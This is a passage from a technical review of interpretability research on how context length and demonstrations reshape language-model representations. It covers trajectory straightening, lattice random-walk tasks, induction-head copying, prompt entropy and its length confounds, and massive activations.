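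However, the resemblance has limits. A soft prompt can affect later tokens only through attention, as demonstrations do, while LoRA changes the computation inside the layers. Using neighbour overlap, Doimo and colleagues also found that fine-tuning changes the first half of the network. Neighbour overlap and capacity measure different things, since points may exchange neighbours within a class without making the classes easier to separate. Kirsanov and colleagues did not fine-tune any weights, so a direct comparison would require measuring the capacity of a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on the same sentences.

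Soft prompts may lack the peak around layer 12 because they contain no example sentences, or because they are much shorter than a prompt with forty demonstrations. Training a soft prompt with about a thousand vectors would help distinguish these explanations. If the peak were still missing, a long prompt would evidently not be enough to produce it.

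## How longer context straightens the path from token to token

In *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026) compared continuous sequences, which contain no demonstrations, with question-answer prompts in Gemma-2-27B, a Google model with 46 layers. At each layer, they followed the path that the representations trace from one token to the next. Longer context straightened this path in continuous sequences, but demonstrations straightened it only in some parts of a prompt.

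### Turning angles and extrapolation

Let x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on be the vectors of successive tokens at one layer. The step from token k to the next is vₖ = xₖ₊₁ − xₖ, and the turning angle is the angle between two successive steps:

cₖ = arccos[ (vₖ · vₖ₊₁) / (‖vₖ‖ × ‖vₖ₊₁‖) ].

A turning angle of 0° means the path goes straight on, and 180° means it doubles back. The curvature of a sequence is the average of its turning angles. Straightening at a given layer is the curvature at the first layer minus the curvature at that layer, so a positive value means the path is straighter than it was at the first layer.

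For example, suppose the first layer places three tokens at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1). The steps are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the path turns by 90°. If a later layer places the same tokens at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 0.5), the steps are (1, 0) and (1, 0.5), and the path turns by 26.6°, a straightening of 63.4°.

A path through three unrelated vectors turns by about 120°, which is more than one might expect. In a space with thousands of dimensions, three random points are all about equally far apart, so the path follows two sides of a nearly equilateral triangle.

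A straight path might make prediction easier because the next position can be extrapolated from the last two. If every step has length 1, adding the last step to the current position gives the next position exactly on a straight path, but misses by 2 sin(θ/2) when the path turns by an angle θ. This error is 0.52 at 30°, 1 at 60° and 1.73 at 120°. Predicting no movement always misses by 1, so adding a full step helps only when the path turns by less than 60°. A short enough step helps at any angle below 90°. A fall in the average angle from 120° to 100° would therefore count as straightening but would not make this kind of extrapolation useful.

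The idea comes from research on vision. Hénaff and colleagues found in 2019 that the human visual system straightens sequences of natural images, as King, Fedorenko and Hosseini (2026) recount in *Representational Curvature Modulates Behavioral Uncertainty in Large Language Models*. In *Large language models implicitly learn to straighten neural sentence trajectories*, Hosseini and Fedorenko (2023) tested the hypothesis on language models and found that curvature starts near its chance level and falls to a minimum in the middle layers, especially for predictable text. Something similar may happen when people listen. In *The human language processing system straightens natural speech*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) measured brain responses to natural speech and found the most curved paths in lower-level auditory areas and straighter ones further along the cortical hierarchy.

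It is doubtful that language models extrapolate along these paths. *Trajectory Dynamics in Language Model Hidden States Predict Human Processing Costs* (2026) reports that at the layer most relevant to prediction, the direction of one word-to-word step is almost unrelated to the direction of the next. It concludes that the path exists in the representations but the model does not use it for its own processing.

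Hosseini and colleagues first measured straightening in ordinary prose, using 600 passages from LAMBADA, a collection of stories whose last word is predictable only from the whole passage. Straightening increased from the early layers, peaked in layers 15 to 25, then gradually declined. They suspect that the late layers bend the path again because the vectors must align with individual vocabulary entries. Shuffling the tokens within each passage greatly reduced the straightening, so it depends on the order of the text and not only on the model's design.

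### Words arranged on a lattice

Researchers can't control exactly what a model can learn from prose in its context, so Hosseini and colleagues adapted a task from *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2025). Park and colleagues placed 16 common words, such as "apple", "bird" and "math", at random on a 4 × 4 lattice. A random walk moves from each word to one of its horizontal or vertical neighbours. The prompt contains only the words visited, in order, for example "apple bird milk sand sun plane opera", and the model has to continue it with a neighbour of the last word.

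The lattice can't be inferred from the words' ordinary meanings. To see whether it appeared in the representations anyway, Park and colleagues averaged each word's vectors over its occurrences in the last 50 tokens. This gives one point per word, unlike a prompt cloud or a token cloud. They then projected the 16 averages onto their first two principal components. In Llama-3.1-8B, the points did not resemble the lattice when there was little context. With enough context, they formed a recognisable, slightly distorted lattice at layer 26 of 32. The same happened with words arranged on a ring and on a hexagonal lattice.

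Their measure is the Dirichlet energy, which adds up the squared distances between the vectors of connected words. Take three words A, B and C, where A is connected to B and B to C. If they lie along a line at positions 0, 1 and 2, the energy is 1² + 1² = 2. If B and C swap places, it is 2² + 1² = 5. Low energy means connected words lie close together. The energy would also be zero if all words had the same vector, but the projections show that the vectors remained apart. Park and colleagues prove that when the vectors minimise this energy without all being the same, plotting them on their first two principal components draws the graph in a plane.

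The energy reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to climb steeply. Park and colleagues take this order as a sign that the model first infers the structure and then uses it to predict. They also found that the amount of context needed before the steep climb grew as a power law of lattice size.

A projection onto the directions of largest variance can mislead, because what matters for a task can lie in directions that account for less of the variance. Park and colleagues arranged the seven days of the week on a ring in a scrambled order. With enough context, the model predicted well on the scrambled ring, yet the first two principal components still showed the normal week. The scrambled ring appeared only in the third and fourth.

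### A new walk after short and long context

Hosseini and colleagues used a 6 × 6 lattice of words and walks of up to 1,024 tokens. They inserted a five-word test walk that followed the rules of the lattice, but no run of four words from it had appeared earlier in the prompt. The test walk came within the first 64 tokens in the short-context condition and within the last 64 in the long-context condition. Each condition had 200 sequences.

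The model scored valid and invalid next words about the same with short context, but scored valid ones clearly higher with long context. The shape of the path also changed in layers 15 to 25. The table gives each change as an effect size, the difference between the two averages in standard deviations.

| Measure | Change with long context | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Straightening | Higher | 0.75 |
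| Menger straightening | Higher | 1.39 |
| Participation ratio | Lower | 1.37 |
| Elongation | Higher | 0.93 |

If the values follow a bell curve, an effect size of 0.75 means that the average walk after long context is straighter than about 77% of walks after short context. The two groups still overlap considerably.

The other three measures provide less evidence than three independent measures would. Menger curvature is the inverse of the radius of the circle through three points. Hosseini and colleagues first scale both steps to length 1, which makes the curvature 2 sin(θ/2), where θ is the turning angle. Because it depends only on that angle, it can't confirm the result independently. It gives less weight to differences between very sharp turns, which may be why the effect is larger. Elongation is 1 − λ₂/λ₁, where λ₁ and λ₂ are the two largest variances along the principal components.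 With variances of 4, 1 and 1, it is 0.75. The participation ratio depends on the same variances.

Hosseini and colleagues also computed the participation ratio from only seven tokens, the five-word test walk and the two words before it. Seven points span at most six dimensions, so the ratio can't exceed 6. Its fall shows that a short stretch of one prompt extends in fewer directions, but we can't infer from it whether the prompt cloud has a lower dimension.

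The lattice that Park and colleagues observed could produce all these changes without any extrapolation. Away from the edges, a random walk goes straight, turns left, turns right or goes back with equal probability. If the words' vectors formed a perfect flat map of the lattice, the average turning angle would be (0 + 90 + 90 + 180)/4 = 90°. If the vectors were unrelated, going back would still give 180°, but each of the other three moves would give 120°, and the average would be 135°. The appearance of the map alone would straighten the path by an average of 45°. It would also lower the participation ratio, because points on a flat map vary along at most two dimensions.

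Extrapolation would not help on such a map, because each move in the walk is random and the direction of the last step gives no information about the direction of the next. The map could still help with prediction by showing which words are near the current one, but the path's straightness would then be only a side effect.

Hosseini and colleagues also tracked the model at five context lengths between 64 and 1,024 tokens. Average straightening correlated at 0.87 with the gap between the scores of valid and invalid words, and at 0.99 with the scores of the valid words alone. With only five points, the correlation of 0.87 is not significant at the usual 5% level (p is about 0.055). The correlation of 0.99 is significant, but any two quantities that grow steadily with context length will correlate strongly. A more informative test would hold the length fixed and check whether the model predicts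 better on the walks with the straightest paths.

The conditions also differ in position, since short-context walks come near the start of the prompt and long-context walks near the end. One could separate the effect of position from that of learning the lattice by keeping the test walk near the end and filling the earlier part of the prompt with a walk over a different arrangement of the same words. If the path were still as straight as in the long-context condition, position or length, rather than learning the lattice, would explain the change.

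### Copying as a simpler explanation

A model can predict the next word of a walk without any map, because induction heads can copy a word that followed the current one earlier in the prompt. If "bird" followed "apple" earlier, "bird" is a valid continuation whenever "apple" comes up again. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* therefore uses a harder version of the task, in which the model has to give a word two steps away.

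Hosseini and colleagues tested whether the model was copying by including the whole test walk once near the start of the prompt. This hardly changed the scores and left the path just as straight. They conclude that the model doesn't rely solely on copying.

That conclusion is too strong for this test, because only whole walks and runs of four words were new. A 6 × 6 lattice has 60 connections, or 120 ordered pairs of neighboring words, so a walk of 1,024 words contains each pair about 8.5 times on average. One more appearance would make little difference to a model that copied pairs. In a walk of 64 words, each pair appears only about 0.5 times on average, so copying also explains why the model does poorly with short context.

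*In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (Arditi, 2026) tested the copying explanation on the 4 × 4 lattice by switching off attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B. Accuracy was about 0.90 with all heads on. It fell to about 0.40 without the 32 strongest induction heads and about 0.30 without the 32 strongest previous-token heads. Switching off 32 random heads lowered it only to about 0.85.

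However, removing the induction heads did not destroy the lattice picture, but removing the previous-token heads did. Arditi's explanation is that the token before a word in a random walk is always one of its neighbours. If each word's vector picks up part of the previous word's vector, its average over many occurrences contains a bit of every neighbour, which moves neighbours closer together. To check this, he gave 16 words random vectors and added to each the average of its neighbours' vectors. The lattice appeared in the projection after a single round. The lattice could thus be a by-product of copying and have no role in prediction.

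The same mixing would straighten the path. Let e₁, e₂ and so on be unrelated vectors of equal length, one for each token, with no word repeated nearby. If each token's representation is eₖ + a·eₖ₋₁, the cosine of the average turning angle is about

−(1 − a)² / [1 + (1 − a)² + a²].

Without mixing (a = 0), the cosine is −1/2 and the angle is 120°. With a = 1/2, the cosine is −1/6 and the angle is about 100°. Mixing therefore straightens the path by about 20° even for a random sequence, just as a moving average smooths a jagged curve.

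But simple mixing can't explain why the path keeps getting straighter as context grows, because previous-token heads are already active at the start of the prompt. Arditi acknowledges the same problem for the lattice picture, which becomes clear only after many tokens. He also notes that real attention heads transform what they copy, while his calculation adds the neighbours' vectors unchanged.

Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, argue that copying and a representation of the whole graph work side by side. They gave Llama-3.1-8B prompts that alternated between stretches of walks on a lattice and on a ring. When both graphs used the same 16 words in equal proportion, the projections showed both shapes, in separate directions. They contend that copying would have produced a single blend. Their numerical evidence is less clear. In a ring experiment, normalised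 Dirichlet energy rose from 0.785 with short context to 0.828 with long context, although a better representation of the ring should have lowered it.

They also replaced the final token's vector in a ring prompt with the one from a lattice prompt that ended in the same word. In late layers, this almost fully transferred the preference for lattice neighbours, even for pairs that never appeared in the ring prompt. But those pairs could have appeared in the lattice prompt, so the inserted vector may carry a prediction copied from there. Adding the average difference between lattice and ring vectors is a better test, because it uses the same direction for every word. This recovered 45% of the difference in preference between the two kinds of prompt, but had much less effect on pairs absent from the ring prompt.

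A model that represents the lattice may still be unable to use it for anything else. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, found lattice-like representations in three Gemma 3 models and OLMo-2-13B. The models reliably continued a walk when they had to do so immediately, but struggled when a few formatting tokens separated the walk from the answer, even though they represented the lattice equally well in both cases.

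In a second task, Lepori and colleagues followed the walk with examples of a rule, such as mapping each word to the word two places below it. Accuracy reached about 40% on a 4 × 4 lattice. When the prompt stated every word's coordinates, some models exceeded 75%, so difficulty with the rule explains only part of the failure. The lattice was also less distinct in the vectors for words in the examples than in the vectors for words in the walk. A change in geometry, including a straighter path, therefore doesn't guarantee that the model can use the information it reflects.

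### A hidden lattice and missing transitions

Hosseini and colleagues made copying harder by hiding the lattice behind categories of words. Each of the 16 positions on a 4 × 4 lattice stands for a category of four words, such as animals, food or body parts. The walk moves between categories, but the prompt shows only one randomly chosen word from each category the walk visits. The long context now has up to 2,048 tokens.

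The 24 connections, each with two directions and 16 word combinations, give 768 possible pairs. Each pair appears about 2.7 times in a long prompt, compared with 8.5 times on the simpler lattice. The model still learned to favour words from neighbouring categories, and the path in the middle layers became straighter (effect size 1.16).

In the strictest test, Hosseini and colleagues removed certain pairs from the context. If "animals" and "food" are neighbours, for example, the prompt might contain many transitions between the two categories but never from one particular animal to one particular food. When the missing pair came up in the test walk, the model gave the valid words much higher scores than with short context (an effect size of 2.2), though lower than for pairs it had seen (an effect size of 0.78). The path was again straighter than with short context, by 0.6 standard deviations.

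Copying exact pairs cannot explain this success, but copying from similar pairs might. The four words of a category have similar meanings, so their vectors are presumably similar before the walk begins. An attention head that attends to earlier occurrences of "horse" might also attend to "cow" and copy what followed it. The model would then predict a missing pair without representing the lattice as a whole. Assigning four unrelated words to each position would test this, because the walk would then be the only evidence of which words belong together.

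### Questions, formatting and answers

For prompts with demonstrations, Hosseini and colleagues used 100 prompts per task, each with eight solved examples followed by a test question. They divided each example into the question (such as "Q: Latvia"), the formatting tokens before the answer (a line break and "A:"), and the answer ("Riga"). They then compared the straightening of each part from the first example to the last, focusing on prompts where the model answered the test question correctly.

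In the country-capital task, the question's path became much less straight after the first example (an effect size of 2.18) and then stayed about the same. The path through the formatting tokens became straighter with each example. Hosseini and colleagues found no significant change in the straightness of the answer's path (p = 0.72).

The path through the formatting tokens also became straighter when the model had to count the colours in a list or find the position of a fruit among animals, but the answers showed no consistent trend. When the model had to choose the last of five words, straightening first moved in one direction and then recovered, for both the formatting and the answer.

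Hosseini and colleagues found a similar result with riddles, which use more natural language. Each riddle came with five options, and they compared prompts without demonstrations to prompts with eight solved riddles. The demonstrations straightened the path through the list of options (an effect size of 1.8) and made the path through the answer less straight (1.0). The path through the question changed only slightly, and the change was not significant.

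Hosseini and colleagues interpret the formatting tokens as a predictable continuation, like a walk or a story, and the answer as the part where the model does the task. On this view, the model learns a task from demonstrations by some process that straightening doesn't capture.

The division into parts makes this interpretation less certain. The model predicts "Riga" at the colon after "A", which is part of the formatting, and the formatting does become straighter. The results therefore don't separate the effect of repeating a template from the effect of finding an answer. Measuring the turn at the colon separately, and comparing prompts with right and wrong answers, would separate these effects better.

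Short answers are also hard to measure, because a turning angle requires three tokens. If "Riga" is a single token, the angle must include tokens outside the answer, and even a longer name gives only a few angles. With p = 0.72, the data show no clear difference between examples, but they don't show that the answer's path stays the same.

The drop after the first question might not come from learning the task. The first question begins the prompt, while later ones follow other text. Placing an unrelated paragraph before the first question would show whether the drop requires a demonstration or whether any preceding text is enough.

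### One mechanism or several

Hosseini and colleagues conclude that in-context learning involves different processes for different kinds of context, and they compare the model to a Swiss Army knife. In their account, the model processes a long continuous sequence in a way that straightens the path from token to token, but it uses another process for question-answer examples that does not.

The measurements do differ, but they could still come from the same mechanism. Induction heads help to continue random walks, and Yang and colleagues found that classification from demonstrations also depends on them. The same heads could produce a straight path when successive tokens are neighbours on a lattice, and an irregular one when a country is followed by a line break and a capital. The structure of the text would then determine the shape of the path. Switching off the same heads in both kinds of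 prompt would test this more directly than comparing angles.

The evidence also comes from one family of models. Hosseini and colleagues mainly used the base version of Gemma-2-27B, although one appendix caption names the instruction-tuned version. They didn't intervene on the geometry, so their results can't show whether a straighter path improves prediction or only occurs alongside better prediction.

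King and colleagues did intervene, but they used ordinary text and two older models, GPT-2 XL and Pythia-2.8B. They averaged the three turning angles before each token and compared the result with the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, which is high when the model is uncertain. Sharper turns were correlated with greater uncertainty, most clearly in the middle layers. The correlation peaked at about 0.15, so curvature accounts for only about 2% of the variation in uncertainty.

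They then shifted single vectors in a middle layer by a fifth of the length of the next step. Shifts in random directions changed the curvature but did not reliably affect uncertainty. When the shifts followed the recent path, greater curvature increased uncertainty, and the effect was largest in the plane of the last two steps. However, a shift in that plane also changes how similar the vector is to those of the preceding tokens, so the turning angle itself may not be what raises uncertainty.

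King and colleagues also trained small GPT-2 models from scratch with a penalty on curvature. The paths became straighter and the models slightly more confident in their predictions, but their loss on new text stayed about the same. Nobody appears to have tried these interventions on random walks or question-answer prompts in Gemma. Doing so could show whether the straightening that Hosseini and colleagues measured contributes to the model's predictions.

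## What prompt length alone does to the tokens of one prompt

Demonstrations make a prompt longer, so some of the changes that researchers attribute to in-context learning could come from length alone. Extra text adds points to the token cloud and gives later tokens more to attend to. Text added at the end doesn't change the vectors of earlier tokens, but it can still change a statistic computed over the whole cloud.

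Hosseini and colleagues measured the same short test walk after short and long contexts, which kept the number of measured tokens constant. Measures that use every token in the prompt need a correction for length.

### Prompt entropy

The most common of these measures is prompt entropy. Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) compute it in *Layer by Layer* from a T × T matrix, where T is the number of tokens in the prompt and the entry in row i and column j is the dot product of the vectors of tokens i and j. The matrix's eigenvalues show how the vectors' total squared length divides among perpendicular directions. Dividing each eigenvalue by the sum of them all gives shares p₁, p₂ and so on. Prompt entropy is S = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …), the same formula that Schulte and Rügamer applied to clouds of many prompts. Schulte and Rügamer first subtracted the average vector, but prompt entropy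 doesn't include this step, so a component that all tokens share lowers it.

If a prompt has two tokens whose vectors are perpendicular and have length 1, the shares are 0.5 and 0.5, and S is log 2, or 0.69. If the vectors instead have a cosine similarity of 0.8, the shares are 0.9 and 0.1, and S falls to 0.33. If they are identical, S is 0.

### Correcting for length

T vectors can span at most T directions, so S can't exceed log T. This maximum is 4.85 for 128 tokens and 6.24 for 512, a large increase that requires no change in the model. It stops growing once the number of tokens reaches the number of entries in each vector, which is 1,024 in Pythia-410M.

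An obvious correction is to divide S by log T. *Contextual Representation Flow Across Depth in State-Space and Transformer Architectures* (2025) uses a different correction to compare 21 models. It computes an entropy from the square roots of the eigenvalues, raises e to that power to get an effective rank, and divides the rank by the smaller of the token count and the vector length.

Neither correction completely removes the effect of prompt length. Suppose all token vectors have the same norm and every pair has a cosine similarity of 0.5, however long the prompt is.

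| Tokens | Prompt entropy S | S divided by log T | Effective rank divided by T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 3.10 | 0.64 | 0.89 |
| 512 | 3.81 | 0.61 | 0.91 |

The tokens are equally similar in both prompts, but one corrected value falls and the other rises. Small differences between prompts of very different lengths therefore mean little, even after correction, and it is safer to compare equal numbers of tokens.

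The example also contradicts a theorem in *Layer by Layer* that the effective rank can't exceed e^S. At 128 tokens, the effective rank is 113 and e^S is 22. In fact, e^S can't exceed the effective rank, because squaring the singular values makes the shares more uneven. A high effective rank therefore doesn't guarantee a high prompt entropy.

### Repeated, random and longer prompts

Skean and colleagues tested how unusual prompts affect prompt entropy in Pythia-410M. Their earlier paper, *Does Representation Matter?* (2024), describes the design more fully. In two tests, they replaced a growing share of the tokens in 1,000 Wikipedia passages, either with copies of one token from the same passage or with random tokens from the vocabulary. In a third, they generated prompts of different lengths made entirely of random tokens.

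Repeated tokens sharply lowered entropy in the middle layers, while random tokens raised it, mostly in the first few layers. Longer prompts had higher raw entropy, but normalised entropy grew more and more slowly. Skean and colleagues suggest that each additional token adds less unique information.

The measure's arithmetic would produce the same slowdown. Going from 128 to 129 tokens raises the maximum entropy by 0.0078, and going from 512 to 513 raises it by only 0.0020. If the normalisation divides by log T, the result can't exceed 1, so it can't keep growing at a steady rate. Random tokens also lack the grammar and topic that make later words in ordinary text predictable. The length test is therefore weak evidence of how information accumulates in a real prompt.

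The repetition test is more informative because the length stays the same. Identical tokens begin as identical vectors, which lowers the entropy from the start, but this alone doesn't explain why the drop is sharpest in the middle layers.

Adding demonstrations makes a prompt longer, which raises raw entropy, but it also repeats labels and formatting, which probably lowers it. This makes it hard to attribute a change in prompt entropy to the model learning the task.

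Skean and colleagues also compared prompt entropy with accuracy across MMLU subjects. In Llama-3-8B, subjects with lower entropy in the intermediate layers tended to have higher accuracy (a correlation of −0.43). They found no such relationship in Mamba2-8B and suggest that Llama is better at discarding irrelevant details. But Mamba2 answered only 26.8% of the questions correctly, barely better than random guessing, so its accuracy had little variation beyond chance that could correlate with entropy. The subjects also differ in wording and question length, which could affect both entropy and accuracy.

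On prompts from a medical chatbot, entropy values in the transformers' middle layers fell into two distinct groups. Skean and colleagues checked whether prompt length, difficulty or overlap with the training data explained the split, and found that none did.

### Further training in Qwen and Llama

Skean and colleagues also compared Qwen 2.5 with Qwen 2.5-Math, a version trained further on mathematics, across a range of sequence lengths. The mathematics version had higher prompt entropy, which varied less from one example to another. The maximum prompt entropy for a given length is the same for both models, so length can't explain the difference.

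They attribute it to fine-tuning on chains of thought (solutions written out step by step), which they argue makes the model preserve more context. However, Qwen 2.5-Math was also pretrained further on mathematical text, so the comparison can't separate the two causes. Replacing words with random tokens also raises entropy, so higher entropy doesn't necessarily mean more useful context.

Fine-tuning doesn't change prompt entropy in a consistent direction across other models. LLM2Vec adapts Llama-3-8B to produce vectors for whole texts. The version trained without labels has higher prompt entropy than the original model, and the version with an additional supervised stage has lower prompt entropy.

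### One oversized vector in the middle layers

*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) traced much of the low entropy in the middle layers to the first token of the prompt, usually a special marker for the beginning of the text. In the early layers, this token's vector becomes hundreds or thousands of times as long as the others, which is called a massive activation. Many attention heads then put most of their weight on this token, called an attention sink, even though it has no content of its own. Attending to it lets a head contribute almost nothing to the other tokens' representations.

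A short argument shows why one such vector lowers the entropy. Let M be the squared length of the first vector and R the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. The largest eigenvalue is the greatest total squared length that the vectors have along any single direction. Along the direction of the first vector, that vector contributes M, and the others contribute αR, where α is the share of R that lies in this direction. The largest share is therefore at least

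p₁ ≥ (M + αR)/(M + R).

If M is much larger than R, p₁ is close to 1 and the entropy is close to 0, regardless of how the other tokens are arranged. In the middle layers of Pythia-410M, the upper limit on entropy from this inequality nearly equals the measured values.

As the prompt grows, M stays constant, but every new token adds to R. The table shows the effect for perpendicular vectors with 4,096 entries each, where the first vector is 100 times as long as each of the others.

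| Tokens | First vector's share | Prompt entropy S | S divided by log T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 98.7% | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| 1,024 | 90.7% | 0.95 | 0.14 |
| 4,096 | 70.9% | 3.02 | 0.36 |

Here, even the normalised entropy rises more than tenfold, although none of the original vectors has changed. If the first vector were 1,000 times as long as the others, S would stay below 0.1 even at 4,096 tokens. The effect of prompt length on the middle layers therefore depends on the size of the massive activation. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues measured entropy on prompts of at most 1,024 tokens, so their data don't show how quickly the first token's effect weakens in longer prompts.

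The cause of the entropy drop has been tested directly. In Llama-3-8B, the first token's vector becomes huge in the first layer (a "massive activation"). Removing that layer's feed-forward update for this token alone kept the entropy between 0.4 and 0.5, where it otherwise drops to 0.02, and eliminated the attention sink. Pythia-410M and Qwen2-7B develop massive activations at several layers, and removing only one of these updates weakened the drop without eliminating it. The link with attention sinks is less consistent, because in some models the sinks persisted after the entropy had recovered.

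The drop also occurs at the same layers for very different texts. In Pythia-410M, the transition always comes at layer 5, and the profiles look similar for school mathematics, code and prose. Low prompt entropy in the middle layers therefore does not show that a model has isolated what matters for a task, since it also appears when the prompt contains no task. The strength of the attention sinks does vary with the prompt, mostly in the middle and late layers.

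The massive activation also changes how to interpret the results of Skean and colleagues, who used the same Pythia model. They found that the entropy drops markedly only after each sublayer's output joins the residual stream, as expected if the residual stream carries one enormous vector. Repeated tokens could lower the entropy by making the token vectors more alike or by changing the first token's vector's share of the total. Recomputing the entropy without the first token would distinguish these explanations.

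An oversized vector leaves the distances among the other tokens unchanged, so it doesn't erase their information. When Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues trained linear classifiers on each layer's hidden states, the most accurate ones used layers 25 to 75% of the way through the network, where entropy is low. They suggest that low entropy helps by concentrating the useful features in fewer directions, but low entropy and high accuracy could also merely coincide. Retraining the classifiers after removing the massive activation would show whether their accuracy depends on it.

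### The intrinsic dimension of single prompts

Intrinsic dimension is much less sensitive to the first token than prompt entropy is, because it depends on distances between near neighbours. A single point far from all the others hardly affects an average over 1,024 tokens. The same layer can therefore have very low prompt entropy and high intrinsic dimension.

Viswanathan and colleagues measured this dimension in 2,244 prompts from the Pile, a collection of text from 22 sources. They fixed the length at 1,024 tokens, so their results describe the effect of content alone. The dimension peaks in the early to middle layers of Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B, but in OPT-6.7B it peaks around layer 20 of 32.

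The peak rises when the text is less coherent. Besides shuffling tokens, Viswanathan and colleagues replaced between 10 and 100% of the words in Wikipedia passages with random words. The average dimension in Llama-3-8B increased with the share of replaced words. The increase was already visible at 10% and usually levelled off between 40 and 60%. Relevant demonstrations and random filler of the same length could therefore affect a token cloud quite differently.

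Prompts with a higher dimension also tend to be harder for the model to predict. Viswanathan and colleagues measured this difficulty by surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the actual next token, averaged over the prompt. Dimension and surprisal were positively correlated in all four models from the early layers onwards. In OPT-6.7B, the rank correlation was 0.69 or 0.73, depending on the size of the neighbourhood.

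The sign of the correlation between dimension and uncertainty differs between model families only for uncertainty at intermediate layers. Viswanathan and colleagues measured this uncertainty with the Tuned Lens, which learns to translate each layer's vectors into next-token predictions. A higher dimension went with more uncertain intermediate predictions from the early layers on in the GPT-2 models, and from the middle layers on in the Pythia models. In Llama-3-8B, the correlation was about −0.5 around layer 20 and became positive only in the late layers. Viswanathan and colleagues do not explain this reversal.

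Their explanation for the link with the final predictions is a simple model. If the probabilities of D candidate words are drawn uniformly from all possible combinations, the expected entropy of the prediction is

1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/D.

With 10 candidates, this is 1.93, and with 20, it is 2.60. In this model, however, a higher dimension means more possible words by construction. A real model could be confident about a different word at every position, which would give a varied token cloud and very little uncertainty. The correlation was therefore observed in these models and texts, but the geometry does not guarantee it.

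Length also affects how reliable the estimates are. With a dimension of 10, the approximate standard error d/√n is 0.3 for 1,024 tokens but 1.0 for 100. Viswanathan and colleagues saw this effect when they trained a classifier to recognise malicious prompts from their ID profiles. On one dataset, accuracy was 79% for prompts of 100 to 200 tokens and 97% for prompts of 500 to 600. The shortest prompts were not inherently harder to recognise, since a classifier that used the entropy of intermediate predictions reached 97% on them. Comparing the token cloud of a short zero-shot prompt with that of a long few-shot prompt would likewise mean comparing a less reliable estimate with a more reliable one.

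### More context for the same number of points

Taking a single token position from many texts can show the effect of context length without changing the number of vectors in the cloud. *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025) does this for Llama-3.2-1B with 262,144 texts, at positions 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 1,024. Each position gives one prompt cloud. The paper's entropy comes from a small network that learns to encode each vector as a string of bits, so its values are not comparable with prompt entropy.

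This entropy rises with the number of preceding tokens and then levels off, after more tokens in deeper layers than in shallower ones. The rise is unsurprising because the vector at position 1 depends on a single token, while the vector at position 1,024 can reflect a long, nearly unique text. The paper interprets the plateau as a limit on how much information a layer can hold, with the excess lost or distorted. The small network's limited capacity could also produce a plateau.

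*Correlation Dimension of Auto-Regressive Large Language Models* (2025) limited how much preceding text the model could use and measured the correlation dimension, which describes how quickly the number of pairs of points within a given distance grows as that distance increases. For Pythia-1B, it rose from about 3 to about 8 as the context grew to 32 tokens, then gradually fell to about 6.5. Janapati and Ji used a different measure and found a similar rise, followed by a plateau or decline, as they added demonstrations. A curve of this shape evidently doesn't require demonstrations.

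*Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* (2026) measures much longer prompts. It compares models with 0.6 billion parameters by the effective rank of the tokens in 32,000-token prompts. At this length, the number of entries in each vector limits the rank, so adding tokens no longer raises the maximum. Because all the measurements use the same length, they don't show how the rank changes as a prompt grows from hundreds to thousands of tokens.

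### Random text as a control for length

*Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems* (2026) studies 12 models on two tasks and introduces a control for prompt length that uses random text as long as the demonstrations. It compares how far the representation moves from its zero-shot position with demonstrations in the prompt and with random text. The "content delta" is the part of the movement that depends on what the demonstrations contain. The control needs only one extra run of the model per example.

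On SIB-200, a dataset for classifying sentences by topic in many languages, a larger content delta went with a larger benefit from demonstrations (correlation 0.65, p = 0.043). This is modest evidence against the hypothesis that demonstrations reduce accuracy when they distort the model's representations, under which the correlation would be negative. The evidence is only modest because the p-value corresponds to about ten data points. The paper also warns that without a length-matched control, such correlations may have the wrong sign.

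Filler made of random tokens raises prompt entropy in the early layers and the intrinsic dimension of the token cloud. Subtracting its effect from the effect of demonstrations would therefore remove the influence of length but add the influence of incoherence. Fluent prose on an unrelated subject would be a better baseline for most purposes.

This control also measures how far representations move, which doesn't determine how their dimension, clusters or class separation change. Doimo and colleagues, Janapati and Ji, and Kirsanov and colleagues all compared zero-shot prompts with much longer few-shot prompts, but none tested unrelated text of the same length. Part of the difference they found could therefore come from the final token's later position, the extra text it can attend to, or the repeated format.

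Prompt length is less likely to explain some of their findings. Doimo and colleagues found that the dimension of the prompt cloud in early layers hardly depends on the number of demonstrations, so the extra length seems to have little effect on it there. Kirsanov and colleagues found that a task's classes are better separated after demonstrations of that task than after demonstrations of another, and both kinds of prompt are presumably about equally long. Jiang and colleagues came closest to a length control when they repeated demonstrations instead of adding new ones, and TDNV stayed about the same.

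A fuller test would put four kinds of text, equal in token count, before the same query: unrelated prose, demonstrations of a different task, demonstrations of the right task with random labels, and correct demonstrations. Differences between the first two would reflect the question-and-answer format, and those between the last two the pairing of inputs with labels. For token clouds, measuring only the query's tokens would keep the number of points the same as in the zero-shot prompt.
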